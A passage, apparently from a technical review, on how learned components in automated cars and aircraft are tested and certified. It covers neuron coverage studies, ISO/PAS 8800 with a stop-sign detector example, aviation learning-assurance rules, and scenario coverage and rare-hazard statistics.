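P switches off, Q stays on, R stays off, and S switches off, so the two inputs cover the pair P and S. In MC/DC, such a pair of tests would prove that P can change the outcome by itself.

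In this example, changing P alone would not have switched S off, because S would have fallen only to zero, which still counts as on. S fell to −14 because Q rose from 0 to 2, and sign-sign coverage does not register that rise because Q counts as on at both values. MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, whereas sign-sign coverage only requires that the other neurons don't switch on or off. Sun and colleagues define three further versions that account for large changes in value, but none holds the other neurons' values fixed.

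They tried the measure on ten small networks that read handwritten digits. Their tests covered between 86.7% and 100% of the pairs. Between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example, which is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. They used adversarial examples as a stand-in for bugs and took the result as a sign that the measure was useful.

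Applying sign-sign coverage to driving would take more work. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), a tool that implements it supports only networks that sort inputs into categories, although the tool's approach can often be extended to networks that output a quantity, such as a steering angle.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Finding adversarial examples with a tool that raises coverage does not show that the coverage helped. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that it probably did not. Coverage testing assumes that inputs exercising the same part of a program behave alike, so testing one gives some information about the others. Coverage measures for neural networks similarly group inputs by the neurons they activate. Li and colleagues found adversarial examples throughout these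 groups but very few natural images, so one successful test gives little information about the rest of its group. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) repeats this argument against using coverage to find faults.

Li and colleagues concluded that earlier tools found faults because they searched for adversarial examples, and that high coverage contributed little. They called their exploration preliminary, but two larger studies followed in 2020.

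Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test suites for eight networks, two of which predicted steering angles. They made each suite by altering 100 images with one of two standard methods for making adversarial examples, which they had modified to also activate more neurons. They compared each suite's neuron coverage with the share of its images that fooled the network. For the steering networks, they divided the predicted angles into two-degree bands and checked whether each prediction fell in the right one.

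Combining eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 comparisons between coverage and finding faults. Only two showed a strong positive correlation, of 0.7 or more, and 33 showed a negative correlation. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to make images less natural. Of 64 comparisons with measures of realism, 44 showed this tendency and only one strongly supported the opposite.

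The study's design may exaggerate the problem, because the search had to balance activating more neurons against fooling the network. As the researchers gave more weight to activating neurons, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Some of the negative correlations may arise only because a search does worse at one task when it has to do two. The study is still good evidence against making neuron coverage a target, which is what Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against. They say they do not consider the measure useless.

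Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, tested whether raising coverage improves a network. In conventional development, tests that reach new code reveal bugs, and fixing those bugs improves the program. The researchers imitated this process with eight networks that recognise digits or small photographs. They generated many adversarial examples, picked the 250 that raised coverage most, added them to the training data and retrained the network. They repeated this until they had 11 training sets, including the original.

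Coverage rose with each addition, but the networks did not become steadily harder to fool. The correlations between the coverage and robustness measures lay between −0.4 and 0.4. Yan and colleagues suggest this is because activating a new neuron, unlike reaching a new statement in a program, may not exercise new behaviour. The network's behaviour may depend on the pattern across all its neurons rather than on which ones are active.

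Sign-sign coverage, which imitates MC/DC more closely, did no better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment on 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so sets with more of these images tended to score lower. The experiment used only one network because the measure took so much computation. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) also found that many coverage measures were insensitive to a test suite's variety and its ability to detect defects.

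These studies mostly use adversarial examples to represent faults, while a road authority would worry more about ordinary scenes that the network misjudges, such as a pedestrian in low sun. Coverage measures might track ordinary mistakes better than adversarial ones. Supporters of these measures would need new evidence to show this, because much of the original case for them also relied on adversarial examples.

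### Work from 2025 and 2026

Research on these measures has continued, and a 2025 survey, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, lists more than 130 references. Some new work still relies on the original analogy. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues that covering more statements makes testers more likely to find a problem in a program, and applies the same reasoning to neuron activity. Yan and colleagues had looked for that kind of relationship between coverage and finding problems five years earlier and had not found it.

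A more promising idea is to measure how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, which fits Yan and colleagues' suggestion about patterns. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage (NLC), which does this and performed strongly in their experiments.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), a critical review of NLC, finds that NLC departs from two basic principles of coverage: adding a test should never lower the score, and running the same tests in a different order should not change it. These departures are serious for certification because an auditor cannot measure how complete the testing was with a score that depends on test order or can fall when a developer adds a test. The review also questions how the original experiments decided which test suites were better.

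### Which of MC/DC's purposes survive

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that it was meant to be used with other methods. Pei and colleagues' tool, DeepXplore, gradually alters an image to make similar networks produce different outputs and to activate an inactive neuron. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the tool darkened the image slightly. Starting from 2,000 images, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 such differences for each steering network.

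Pei and colleagues also tested how including coverage as a goal changed the search, using networks that read handwritten digits. In three runs, it reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14% but made the altered images 7% to 30% more varied, as measured by how far their pixels differed from the originals. Pei and colleagues consider the added variety worth finding fewer disagreements, because an engineer learns little more from a hundred failures with the same cause than from one.

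That defence is reasonable, but a large pixel difference may also mean the image is unrealistic. Yan and colleagues found that coverage-guided tools usually made larger, more visible changes than standard attack methods did. They compare using such images to testing a program with inputs it was never supposed to accept.

Testers can therefore use coverage to decide where to look next, but it is poor evidence that they have looked enough. DeepXplore reached 100% neuron coverage of the steering networks in about 12 seconds or less, starting from 12 images. That figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. A road authority would learn almost nothing from a target that a laptop can meet so quickly.

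Coverage measures for neural networks do not force developers to write detailed requirements. When tests miss a branch in ordinary code, an engineer can read the branch and work out which requirement is missing, but a neuron often has no meaning that could be written as a requirement. DeepXplore also creates its tests by examining the networks, so developers could reach full coverage without writing any requirements.

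These measures also do little to expose unintended functions. A neuron that no test activates is a little like unreachable code, and engineers could investigate or remove it, but a network can do something unintended without having any unused neurons. The network that steered towards the guardrail may have used the same neurons as in normal driving, with slightly different values.

Network coverage therefore serves only one of the three purposes, thoroughness, and only as an aid to searching. It could supplement a test programme, but it would not be an acceptable substitute for MC/DC under Rushby's reading of the aviation standard.

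Requirements can still play a part if developers accept incomplete ones. Salay and Czarnecki recommend writing down whatever rules they can, including changes to an input that should leave the output the same. If F is the network, x is an image and g is a harmless change such as adding light snow, the rule is:

F(g(x)) = F(x)

The guardrail case breaks a rule of this kind, because making an image slightly darker should not change a left turn into a right turn. A tester can recognise that failure without fully specifying good driving or counting neurons. Salay and Czarnecki also propose that developers specify what the training and test data must contain, and that any test added to raise coverage meet that specification. This would keep out the unnatural images that coverage testing tends to encourage, but the quality of the testing would then depend on how well developers specify and check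 their data.

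## Process rules for data and training in aircraft and cars

Reading a network's code reveals little about how a car will drive, so newer rules require records of the training data and the training itself, which shape the network's behaviour. The main rules for cars are in ISO/PAS 8800, a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard when a technology is changing quickly. No law obliges manufacturers to follow it. According to *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), anyone who claims to follow it must meet 49 requirements and produce documents at each stage for an assessor to check.

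Under DO-178C, reviewers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers trace each safety requirement to requirements on the data, such as what the images must show and how people must label them. These data requirements partly replace the missing specification. They state which situations the examples must include, and an assessor can check whether the examples include them, but they don't define the right output for every input.

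### A stop-sign detector, step by step

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies most of this process to one component, a neural network that finds traffic signs in camera images and passes them to the part of an automated car that decides what to do. The example has three layers of requirements: safety requirements (SR), machine learning requirements (MLR) and data requirements (DR).

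| | What it requires |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Where the path has no stop sign, avoid detecting one, with a probability above 99% per frame |
| SR3 | Locate stop signs to within 1.2 metres |
| MLR1 | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs |
| MLR2 | Maintain that score across set levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |
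| DR1 | Use images representative of those from the car's own camera |
| DR2 | Include only signs found on UK roads |
| DR3 | Draw each label box around the entire sign, even if something hides part of it |
| DR4 | Have equally many examples of every sign in the UK regulations |
| DR5 | Have examples of every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 |

Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable for the whole car. They then use the frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking to work out what the stop-sign detector has to achieve. This step produces a definition of the inputs the detector will face and a list of safety requirements.

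SR1 counts frames, although the original concern was missed signs. If errors in successive frames were independent, a detector that succeeds in 95% of frames would miss ten in a row only about once in ten trillion times. But successive frames of one sign look much alike. A detector could miss one sign in twenty completely, perhaps because of graffiti, and still score about 95% by finding the rest in every frame. The car might then drive straight through the junctions with the missed signs.

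Mean average precision, the score used in MLR1, runs from 0 to 1. It combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes fit. A detector can make up for weakness in one of these with strength in another, so a score of 0.90 does not guarantee that it meets SR1. Hawkins says developers must justify the threshold against all three safety requirements, but the example does not include that calculation.

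The next document specifies the data requirements. One of them, DR5, is more demanding than it sounds, because MLR2 has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage. That makes 1,728 combinations. The example's data has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination would take 74,304 images, but the whole collection has about 52,000. Developers can leave out combinations that are not viable, but somebody has to decide which those are. MLR2 also includes only conditions that somebody thought of. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and it leaves out snow.

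The collection and labelling step produces the datasets, records of how the team checked them, and an analysis of how gaps in the data could cause harm. In the example, the car is for the UK, but the images come from German roads. To check DR1, the team confirmed that the camera that took the images had the same resolution as the car's own and performed comparably. That check would not reveal that German signs mostly stand on the right of the road and British ones on the left. For DR2, the team removed signs that don't apply in the UK, but this did not add any missing British signs.

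Some of the data is also synthetic. The team had too few images of heavy rain, so they used generative AI to add rain and glare to existing images and simple mathematical models to add fog. They checked random samples of the AI-generated images for relevance and accuracy. Reviewers can tell whether the rain looks realistic, but not whether it affects the network as real rain would.

**Training record.** Developers log their choices and the reasons for them. In the example, they started from a network that had already learned to interpret the road for an autonomous truck, arguing that the two vehicles face similar scenes. They then trained many candidate models, kept those that met MLR1 and MLR2 on internal test data, and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms. An auditor can reconstruct these steps from the log, but the log doesn't show what the network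 learned. Choosing the best of many candidates also tends to favour one that was lucky on the internal test data, so its score there is probably a little too high.

People who took no part in development assemble a separate set of images for verification. They add extreme conditions and combinations that are hard for people or earlier automated systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. This step produces a verification report. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale.

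That is useful product evidence, but Hawkins does not say how 0.5 relates to the "high" fog in MLR2. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver, but the example includes no test of human drivers. If the detector falls short, developers can ask the engineers responsible for the whole car to restrict driving in fog. They can also retrain and test again, but the verification images become less independent each time developers use them to guide changes.

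Hawkins's example stops before integration and monitoring. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to test the component again once it is part of the car, and to report whether the car meets the original safety requirements. They must also examine differences between the computers used for training and those in the car, because a network compressed to fit a smaller computer may behave slightly differently. After release, failures on the road should lead developers to change the data requirements and possibly retrain the network. Monitoring can miss failures that have no consequences at the time, such as an overlooked stop sign at an empty junction.

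Each step of this chain gives an assessor something specific to question. The records show, for example, that the images come from Germany and that none include snow. They are much weaker evidence that the list of conditions is complete, or that a network that meets the data requirements will work on images unlike those in the data.

### AMLAS and a braking system that exists only in simulation

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York had already published a similar method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. ISO/PAS 8800 mostly sets out what developers must achieve and lets them choose the method. AMLAS is more prescriptive about the evidence, calling for 34 separate artefacts that developers assemble into a safety case for the learned component.

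*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) contains all 34 documents for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically when a car is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK assists a human driver on rural roads. Its developers released both the system and the safety case under an open-source licence, so outsiders can check whether each document supports the claim that depends on it, which they can rarely do with a commercial product.

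SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers say that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Simulation makes several steps of the chain easier. Labels can be exact because the simulator itself places each pedestrian, and developers can generate as many examples of a rare situation as they need. Because the evidence covers only simulated pedestrians on simulated roads, SMIRK shows that a team can complete the whole AMLAS process for one narrow function, but not that doing so makes a real car safe.

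Completing the process also does not establish how much evidence is enough. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite a 2018 case study of pedestrian detection by Gauerhof and colleagues, which found that the industry had not agreed on an amount.

### What carmakers do with ISO/PAS 8800

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied how companies apply ISO/PAS 8800 for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in partnership with IBM. They interviewed 12 people, including safety engineers and researchers, then asked six others to evaluate their proposals for making the specification easier to follow. Some participants knew ISO/PAS 8800 well, but their companies generally had no formal system for following it.

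Participants gave understandable reasons for this. The specification is voluntary and new, and ISO will probably revise it, so a company that follows it closely now may have to redo the work. One participant called the relationship between immature standards and immature technology a "chicken and egg thing".

Participants' accounts of older standards are more worrying for anyone who relies on process evidence. They described teams that wrote the requirements and hazard analyses after the software. One said that companies claim to comply with ISO 26262 but "nobody does that". The same participant said that nobody can maintain a proper safety case through thousands of software updates, and that auditors are reasonable about it: "generally you show evidence that you are doing some job".

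A hazard analysis can change the design if engineers write it before the software. If they write it afterwards, it mostly describes decisions they have already made, but an auditor who sees only the finished document may not be able to tell the difference. Dated records of changes, like the development log in Hawkins's example, would help, provided engineers fill them in as they work.

AI tools may make this problem worse. Participants in the second round of interviews thought such tools could help a great deal with managing data and assembling safety arguments, but all of them opposed full automation. One had seen AI-written hazard analyses in which every sentence looked fine but the technical content could be badly wrong. Assessors have treated thorough documents as a sign of careful work partly because writing them took effort. They will have less reason to when a tool can produce such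 documents in minutes.

The study is small, and two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld relied on what people told them and did not inspect company records. Because so few participants had applied ISO/PAS 8800, they used experience with the older ISO 26262 as a stand-in. They suspected that safety engineers might describe their work too favourably, since arguing for compliance is part of their job. If so, the admissions of shortcuts are probably more reliable than the other answers.

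### Aviation's rules for learned components

Aviation regulators have taken a similar approach but set tighter limits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that it extends ordinary development assurance to data and training. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model performs well enough on inputs that were not in its training data.

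Much of EASA's guidance resembles the chain for the stop-sign detector. Developers set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data, test on independent datasets, and keep records that link each version of the model to the data and training that produced it. EASA also wants a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on its training data. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, researchers were still looking for practical ways to establish such a bound, and EASA supported a project on them called MLEAP.

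EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, are also helping to develop a joint industry standard, which has the number ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies writing it, describes how the draft limits what developers may use machine learning for:

- The model must learn from labelled examples before it enters service, and must not keep learning in flight.
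- Developers must enclose the model and its data processing in a bounded unit, the "machine learning constituent", which they can then assess as a single item.
- The standard applies only up to Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels.

The standard is late. After its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's web page for the European working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group expects to publish supporting reports in June 2027, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

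EASA's rules are not final either. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance that covers reinforcement learning and, for the first time, systems that may operate with no person present.

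### A network that recommends a cruising altitude

The FAA has preferred to learn from individual projects. One is the Recommended Cruise Level function from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace. It suggests the best altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestion. Collins used a small neural network to replace an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The FAA and Collins chose a function at Level D, the lowest level that carries any objectives, so that they could work out what evidence to require without putting a flight at risk. *Finding Common Ground* has a co-author who works at Collins.

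Collins described the network, its operational design domain, the data collection and training, and test results showing that the model met its requirements. The FAA then approved a document setting out how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. It did not relax the requirements even though the network was only one part of a larger system.

This is an unusually favourable case for learned software. The older algorithm can presumably calculate a good altitude for any flight, so engineers can compare the network's answer with it as often as they like. It effectively gives them a specification, which developers of a pedestrian detector lack. The inputs are probably also a fairly small number of quantities, such as weight and altitude, each with a known range. With five such inputs and ten values of each, 100,000 tests would cover every combination, but no similar grid is possible for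 camera images.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) shows how developers might define such a range for a harder task, avoiding collisions between aircraft. They start with how operators will use the whole system, divide its job into functions, and use these to derive the conditions the learned component must handle. To use this method, developers must be able to separate the learned component's job from the rest of the system's.

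Even with these limits, the FAA is concerned that the joint standard emphasises how developers build a model over how the finished model performs, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The FAA expects developers to set requirements for measurable properties of each model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. The standard's drafters describe their approach as performance-based, so they and the FAA disagree partly about emphasis. The FAA's position seems right for learned software, where records mainly serve to make test results trustworthy.

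### When the component is the whole driving policy

A learned driving policy would not qualify under aviation's rules. A car crash can kill several people, and aviation classes software that could cause a few serious or fatal injuries as Level B, above the draft standard's limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also initially reject learned components at Levels A and B. The standard's first edition would also exclude policies trained by trial and error in simulation. These rules do not apply to cars, but they show that driving is far beyond what aviation regulators currently feel able to assess.

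The chain of requirements also starts to break down for an end-to-end policy, which may have no separate parts to assign requirements to. In Hawkins's example, SR1 makes sense because the detector passes its stop-sign detections to a separate decision-making component. An end-to-end policy may output only a planned path. Engineers can still require the car to stop at stop signs, but without detections they cannot check that it detects the sign in 95% of frames or meets the 1.2-metre limit on the sign's position. EASA (2026) warns that even for aviation's learned components, it may be difficult to describe behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

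Data requirements for a driving policy become as open-ended as driving itself. Six conditions produced 1,728 combinations for a stop sign, but a policy also has to deal with road layout, the positions and speeds of everyone on the road, and what they are about to do. Adding ten more features with three levels each would raise the number of combinations to about 100 million, and each would still cover a huge variety of scenes. A requirement for "every viable combination" would then be impossible to meet or even to write down. Requiring data that is representative of the operational design domain instead mostly restates the problem, because developers would still need to know which differences between scenes matter.

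Labels also mean something different when a policy learns by imitating people. A second person can check whether an image contains a stop sign, but the label in imitation learning is what one driver did on one occasion. Another driver might have slowed earlier or given a cyclist more room, and both drivers could be right. Recordings of good drivers also contain few examples of recovering from a bad position, which a policy may need to do after its own small mistakes.

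Developers have two ways to restore some of the links. Where an end-to-end system produces a map of detected objects, as UniAD does, engineers could apply requirements like SR1 to that map. They could then trace a missed sign to a gap in the data, as they would for a separate detector. This would help them find faults, but the path may not depend on the map, so meeting SR1 would not show that the car will stop for the signs it detects. Engineers would have to change the map and check that the path changes accordingly before counting meeting SR1 as evidence about the driving.

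Developers can write requirements for the car's behaviour, such as stopping before the line in a stated share of approaches to a stop sign, across set ranges of speed, weather and visibility. They can trace this requirement to a data requirement for enough recorded approaches in those conditions, and to an independent set of tests. Nobody has to interpret the network to check that the car meets the requirement, and meeting it is better evidence of safety than a detection score because it concerns what the car does.

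Behavioural requirements work best where traffic law or physics supplies a clear standard. "Slow down enough for a pedestrian who might step out" is harder to turn into a number. A car can also satisfy each rule separately but handle a conflict between them badly, for instance when stopping at the line would mean being hit from behind. Developers would end up with a partial specification that covered familiar manoeuvres better than unusual ones. The confidence it justified would depend largely on whether the tests sampled enough of the situations in which those manoeuvres go wrong.

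## Testing coverage of driving situations

Scenario coverage measures how much of the range of driving situations the tests have sampled. Full branch coverage has a definite meaning because programmers can count the branches in a program, but developers can't count driving situations in the same way. Scenario coverage therefore depends on how they divide up the range of situations and on what they can infer about the parts they never tested.

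### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts situations into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: following another car on a dry motorway | Area 2: pedestrians in low sun, whom the developers know the car sometimes misses |
| Unknown | Area 4: something nobody thought of, which the car handles well | Area 3: something nobody thought of, which makes the car drive dangerously |

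According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), developers must evaluate the risk from area 2 and change the system where that risk is too high. For area 3, they must use statistical testing to show that the remaining risk is low enough.

ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. This situation belongs to area 3 until a test drive reveals it, and then it moves to area 2. Engineers can then retrain the network, add a sensor or restrict where the system operates. If the car then passes new tests, the situation moves to area 1. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), developers repeat this process to reduce unknown hazards "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

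The size of each area represents the number of situations in it, not the amount of risk. Developers could remove a thousand situations from area 3 and hardly improve safety if each one occurs once a century. A single common situation left there could still cause most of the crashes.

The boundaries also move when the car changes. A situation counts as hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour, so the same junction can be in area 1 for one version of a learned driving policy and in area 2 for the next. Retraining adjusts weights that the policy uses in every situation, so developers have to retest situations they had already cleared.

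They also have to decide what counts as hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) notes that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the term, although the four areas depend on it. ISO 21448's sample targets leave the numbers blank, as in "one accident per X km". *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 suggested methods for evaluating the remaining risk but finds no figures for how many hazardous situations exist or how often they occur.

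### From an operational design domain to a list of tests

Developers usually start by breaking the operational design domain (ODD) into attributes, such as road type, weather, light, speed limit and the kind of road user nearby. PEGASUS, a German research project, organised these attributes into six layers, from road geometry to weather. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) review this and other approaches in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*.

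Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer proposed in 2018 that a situation be described at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed of 60 to 130 km/h. A concrete scenario fixes each value, for example 12 metres and 90 km/h, so that testers can run it.

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with five values each. The number of combinations is:

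5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

At a minute per test, one simulator would need more than 18 years to test every combination of ten attributes. A thousand simulators could do it in a week. But real roads have more than ten relevant attributes, and twenty would give about 95 trillion combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one test. If each attribute has five values, any two attributes have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and one test can include only one of these, so developers need at least 25 tests. With 25 tests, they can cover every pair for at most six attributes, so ten attributes take somewhat more, though still only a few dozen.

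This saves a great many tests, but it relies on hazards arising from one or two attributes at a time. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, so a suite of 40 tests can include at most 32% of them. Mühlenstädt and Bause report that developers usually measure coverage for single factors or combinations of two or, at most, three.

Some hazards come from unusual combinations of ordinary things. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, gives the example of a person standing at a stop sign with a hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. The training data may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but very few examples of this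 combination.

Pairwise coverage also leaves out timing. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two cars approaching a merge at the same constant speed, with a danger zone that extends 5 metres either side of the merge point. They can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If the other car is 40 metres further back, the tested car will merge safely even if it ignores the other car. A checklist would still record a pass for "merging with traffic". Li and colleagues call this false acceptance and recommend tests that the car would fail if it did not change its speed.

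A list of starting conditions also does not determine how other people will react. A driver on the main road may slow down to let the car in or speed up to close the gap, depending on what the car does. Many simulated tests move the other vehicles along fixed paths, so a vehicle may drive straight into a tested car that hesitates. Li and colleagues think that designing realistic, reactive traffic that is demanding but fair is as hard as designing a safe autopilot.

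### Comparing patterns of traffic

Mühlenstädt and Bause try to capture more of the relationships between road users. They represent a scene as a graph, where each point is a road user and each link records whether one is ahead of, behind, beside or facing another. They define 18 common patterns of two to five road users and use a program to search for them in every scene.

They applied the method to 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a dataset recorded on roads in six American cities, and to 2,050 scenes that they generated in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Some patterns were much more common in one set than in the other:

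| Pattern | Share of road scenes | Share of simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead leaves the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle follows another, with nobody else nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

They also found gaps within patterns. In simulated scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the one alongside rarely travelled at 12 to 15 metres per second, although real vehicles in that position did travel at those speeds. These gaps arose because the researchers generated the simulated traffic largely at random. A developer who finds such gaps can fill them.

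The list of patterns is incomplete. Overall coverage of the graphs' points was 62%, which suggests that more than a third of the road users fitted none of the 18. Mühlenstädt and Bause therefore trained a neural network to convert each graph into 192 numbers, so that similar scenes have similar numbers and nobody has to list patterns in advance. An assessor would need evidence that scenes with similar numbers are similarly difficult for the car being tested. The analysis mostly uses single moments, so it misses timing, although the researchers describe how to link several moments in one graph.

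### Estimating what nobody has seen

Comparing a test suite with road data can only reveal gaps that the road data happens to show. The Good–Turing rule, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates how much is missing from the road data as well. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), a paper on sorting data into groups, describes the rule in a form that also suits driving:

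chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a developer records 10,000 junction crossings, sorts them into types, and finds that 120 types occurred exactly once. The chance that the next crossing will be a new type is about 120 / 10,000, or 1.2%. A car that crosses 100 junctions a day would encounter a new type about once a day.

If we remove each crossing from the record in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 9,999, it will be missing in exactly 120 cases. So 1.2% of the crossings would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

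The estimate works only if the recorded crossings are independent samples of the conditions the car will meet later. Ten thousand crossings recorded in one city in summer reveal little about another city in winter. The estimate is also unreliable for small samples, and it measures novelty rather than danger, because the car may handle most new types of crossing well.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the developer only distinguishes junctions with traffic lights from those without, both types will appear many times within hours and the estimate will be zero. If a type includes everyone's exact speed and position, nearly every crossing will be unique and the estimate will be close to 100%. A developer could therefore improve the figure by merging types, without any more testing. An assessor should insist that developers fix the types before collecting data, and should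 ask whether situations of the same type really require the same driving.

A related weakness is that seeing a type once is little evidence of how reliably a system handles it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the rule to estimate how often a system will meet types observed fewer than some minimum number of times. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, replaces exact types with similarity. Yi considers the chance that the next observation will resemble something seen exactly k times in n observations, and shows that the worst-case mean squared error of an estimate is of order √k / n when k is between one and half of n. This holds for any definition of similarity that the researcher fixes in advance. The result does not cover k = 0, which is the chance of meeting something unlike anything in the record.

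### Many rare hazards

How much testing helps depends on whether the remaining risk comes from a few hazards or many. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. Each car's maker tests for a billion miles and fixes whatever it finds.

| | Few hazards | Many hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different hazards | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
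| Found in a billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixes | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 hazards, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful fixes improve the car by only 1%. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that if the real world is like this, repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may never make it acceptably safe. The car would also need to detect unfamiliar situations so that it can respond cautiously.

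Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real number of hazards. The Good–Turing rule could help a company tell which case it is closer to, because it estimates the chance that the next surprise will be new from the share of surprises seen only once. Each car would have about a thousand surprises during the test. Hardly any would be the only one of its kind if there were 100 hazards, but about 990 would be if there were 100,000, so the chance that the next surprise is new would be about 99%. A company that keeps recording new kinds of surprises should not expect much from fixing them one by one.

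Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put more emphasis on rarity itself, which they consider a problem whether or not the hazards form a long tail. Koopman's example also optimistically assumes that every fix works. In his more recent essay, he cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to remove.

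### When passing the hardest test is not enough

Engineers often save effort by testing only the worst case. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, they don't need to test it with lighter vehicles. Li and colleagues argue that this reasoning works for an automated car only if the car is "rational", meaning that if it passes a hard test, it will also pass easier versions of that test.

They set up tests in which this can be checked. The tested car approaches a point where its path meets another road. A second vehicle is coming along that road at the speed limit, and a third is standing still beyond the meeting point. The car can wait, or it can go first and stop behind the stationary vehicle. From its acceleration and braking, the researchers work out the smallest gaps at which it could still go first safely:

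- The arriving vehicle must be at least as far away as it would travel in the time the car needs to reach the meeting point.
- The stationary vehicle must be at least one braking distance beyond that point, given the speed the car will have reached.

The hardest test uses exactly these two gaps. If either gap gets larger, every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. A rational car that passes the hardest test must therefore pass all the others from the same starting position and speed. This means a few tests can replace a very large number.

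Li and colleagues tried this in simulation on eight openly available autopilots, four modular and four end-to-end. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs or traffic lights. Five of the eight passed a harder test and then failed an easier one:

| Autopilot | Design | Share of tests with such a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% of lane changes |
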